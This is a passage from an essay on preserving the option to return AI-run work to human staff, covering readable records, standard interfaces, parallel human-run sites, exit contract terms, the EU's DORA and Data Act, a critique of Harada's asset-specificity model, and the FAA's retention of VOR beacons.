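Cris Thomas, a security strategist, called the pursuit of manual modes at the expense of better cyberdefences "a step backward". This is a strong objection when the two compete for the same budget. But manual controls help when a supplier goes bankrupt or an AI system performs badly, problems that better cyberdefences don't address.

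### Human-readable originals

Storing original documents, such as the insurer's claims letters, costs an organisation little, but keeping them current costs more. Once staff stop using the files, an AI system may record new decisions only in its own format, and the readable version gradually goes out of date. An organisation can test for this by giving a clerk one of last month's cases and only the readable file, and seeing whether the clerk can finish the case.

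Harada (2026), in *The asset specificity dilemma and emergence of general purpose technologies*, describes a 1997 fire that stopped the plant of Aisin, which supplied brake valves to Toyota. More than 60 firms, some with no previous ties to Toyota, quickly retooled and made the parts from Aisin's blueprints. The blueprints would have been of little use without those firms' machines and skilled staff, so the case supports keeping both readable original designs and general-purpose capacity.

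Original records can also be readable and still too complicated to use. For example, the FAA publishes the limits of each navigation beacon, but a pilot who has just lost GPS needs a map of the gaps in beacon coverage.

### Standard interfaces

If two systems communicate through a common standard, their owner can replace one without changing the other. The FAA benefited from this when it extended the range of its beacons, because every existing receiver could use them. The main drawback is that a buyer that keeps to the standard has to do without features that only one supplier offers.

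A standard does not guarantee that anyone will keep making the product. When the FAA surveyed the market for beacons in 2025, it found only two companies with viable products, and they met its specification to varying degrees.

A clerk needs a screen to use a connector built for AI agents, so standard interfaces alone do not let an organisation return work to people. They are also the design choice that organisations are most likely to mistake for a way to do so.

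### A parallel human-run site

A parallel site keeps premises, routines and skills together, so people don't have to be tested in a building designed for machines. It costs whatever AI would have saved on the work done there. Suppose an AI system handles a million cases a year at $3 each, while people would cost $5 each. Leaving 5 percent of the cases with people costs an extra $100,000 a year. If the site would cut the cost of a full return to human operation by $2 million, it pays for itself when the chance of returning is above 5 percent a year.

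Even a small site can grow quickly if its staff can teach. If each worker trains two newcomers every three months, the team triples each quarter, so a team with 5 percent of the necessary staff could do all the work after nine months. A team with 0.5 percent would take 15 months. By this arithmetic, having some experienced people matters much more than having many, provided the organisation can find recruits and space for them.

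Kroger's retained stores are the best evidence for this choice, but Kroger would have had them anyway. A site kept only as a fallback is harder to justify because it will look inefficient beside the AI system every year. Managers may close it, let its staff use the same AI, or send it only unusual cases. Any of these leaves the organisation with fewer people who can do the ordinary work.

### Contract terms

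A customer can negotiate a short notice period, a cap on exit payments, continued service while it leaves, and ownership of its records and training examples. It usually pays a higher price for these terms, as Anthropic's business customers do if they decline a multi-year minimum.

Continued service may be the most valuable of these terms for a firm returning work to people, because hiring takes time, just as testing Claude's replacements did at the Pentagon. Contract terms fail if the supplier goes bankrupt or returns the data in a form that only its own software can open. They also do not provide workers, so a firm that can leave at 30 days' notice may still have nobody to do the work when the notice period ends.

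### What DORA and the Data Act require

Two European Union laws turn some of these contract terms into legal duties. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires them to have an exit strategy for each outside technology service that supports a critical or important function. A firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaching its regulatory duties or harming its clients. It must document its exit plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period in which the supplier continues the service.

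The Data Act covers cloud services in general, which will often include AI models that customers use over the internet. Its switching rules have applied since 12 September 2025. A supplier can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave, and then normally has 30 days to complete the switch. The supplier can take up to seven months if a faster change is technically unfeasible, and the customer can extend the period once. Suppliers may charge no more than their costs for switching until 12 January 2027, and nothing after that.

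| Rule | Change of supplier | Return to people |
|---|---|---|
| Tested exit plan (DORA) | Covered directly | Covered only if the firm names people as its alternative |
| Continued service (DORA) | Time to install a new system | Time to hire and train |
| Limited notice and an extendable switching period (Data Act) | Covered directly | Available if the firm moves its data to its own computers |
| Export of data (Data Act) | In a form that software can read | Useful only if staff can open and understand it |
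| End of switching charges (Data Act) | A small saving | A small saving |

Both laws mainly protect the ability to change suppliers. DORA requires firms to plan for moving a service to another provider or bringing it in-house, but bringing it in-house can mean running the software themselves. A bank could comply by replacing one AI model with another, or by running an open model on its own computers, without employing anyone who could do the work by hand. It could also plan to have people do the work, and for a small task that might be the cheapest way to comply.

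The Data Act has further gaps. Its definition of switching charges leaves out early-termination penalties, so a customer that leaves partway through a three-year minimum-spending commitment may still owe the rest. Suppliers can withhold material that contains their trade secrets, which might include parts of a fine-tuned model. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed relaxing the rules for some older contracts, including those for custom-made services. Heavily adapted AI systems, whose customers find it hardest to leave, could fall into that group.

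In the earlier example, hiring and lost output made up $3 million of the insurer's $4 million cost of returning to human staff, and neither law reduces those two costs much. Supervisors could address this by asking a firm to test its exit plan as if no supplier's AI were available. Staff would have to complete real cases without AI, which would quickly show whether any of them still could.

### Harada's model of the asset specificity dilemma

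General-purpose alternatives are useful only if somebody builds them. Harada models when firms create general-purpose technologies, such as electricity or machine tools, which begin in one industry and spread to many. A general-purpose technology is different from a general-purpose asset, because a machine may remain tied to one customer while the know-how gained from building it becomes useful elsewhere.

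In the model, a firm builds up a stock *K* of assets that are specific to one partner. They earn *AK* − *bK*² a year, so each addition earns less than the one before. The firm keeps a share *β* of these earnings and pays to replace assets as they wear out. *β* is 1 if the firm owns both stages of production and lower if it deals with an independent partner. Once *K* passes a threshold, the know-how becomes general and earns the firm another *dK*² a year.

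Harada's dilemma is that ownership protects the returns on specific assets today, but dealing through the market may do more to develop and spread a general technology. The outcome depends on what the firm expects:

- If it does not foresee the breakthrough, an owner is more likely to reach it, because owners invest more.
- If it is certain of the breakthrough, market dealing can be more profitable, provided the extra earnings are large.
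- If it thinks a breakthrough is merely possible, a firm that keeps little of its present earnings can have more to gain from trying. Harada gives Intel and other early semiconductor companies as examples.

For example, suppose *A* is 10, *b* is 1 and the yearly upkeep is 2 per unit of *K*. Before any breakthrough, an owner does best with 4 units and makes 16 a year. A firm that keeps half the earnings does best with 3 units and makes 4.5. If the threshold is 3.5 units, only the owner reaches it, as the first result predicts.

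The second result is much less convincing. With *d* at 0.45, the firm that keeps half the earnings expands to 30 units and makes 45 a year, while an owner stops at about 7 units and makes 29. But at 30 units, ordinary earnings are 300 − 900, a loss of 600, and the firm comes out ahead only because its partner bears half of that loss. In general, Harada's equations imply that a firm that foresees the breakthrough prefers the market only when its ordinary earnings are negative, and it is hard to see why the partner would stay.

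Another of Harada's propositions is false. It states that when no breakthrough is expected, market dealing is better whenever the firm keeps more than a certain share, which is 4 percent with these numbers. The firm above keeps 50 percent and makes 4.5, compared with 16 for the owner. Harada proves the third result only for shares close to zero, and a firm in this model would hold no assets at such shares. For larger shares, the result may or may not hold.

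The intuition behind the third result is still useful. A company whose specialised AI system works well gains little today from a general-purpose alternative, so it is unlikely to build one. A firm that can sell the alternative to many customers is more likely to do so. Harada's main historical example fits this, since American machine tools began inside textile companies and spread after independent makers took over the business. Harada recommends common standards and lower switching costs. These are sensible policies, but such histories support them more than the model does, because Harada has not tested it against data.

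### Who pays for reversibility and who benefits

The organisation that builds the asset normally pays the premium, but much of the benefit can go to others. In the hall example, wide aisles add a premium of 3 and have a 10 percent chance of saving the owner 15. The owner's expected saving is only 1.5, so the owner won't pay. If customers would also lose 30 when the hall stopped working and people could not take over, their expected saving would be 3. The total expected saving would then be 4.5, which is more than the premium. Customers could pay more for a reliable service, or a regulator could require the wider aisles.

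Workers benefit too, since a parallel site keeps some of them employed and their skills current. AI suppliers are the most likely to lose, because a customer that can return to human workers can refuse a price rise. Suppliers therefore have a reason to offer discounts to customers who give up that option.

The government pays most of the cost of the radio beacons (VORs), and private pilots get most of the benefit. Airlines rely mainly on a separate backup that uses distance-measuring beacons, and the FAA is adding about 123 of those. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents private pilots, argued from 2011 for keeping more VORs. AOPA's *FAA begins decommissioning VORs* reports that the FAA cut its planned closures from about 500 to 308 and raised the number of fallback airports from 145 to 189.

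The FAA has to fund repairs to that larger network, not the pilots who won it. The agency saves money every year it postpones them, and the effects of neglect appear only when GPS fails. Private owners still have to pay for their own receivers and practice. An owner with neither would get almost nothing from the beacons in an outage, however many the FAA keeps.
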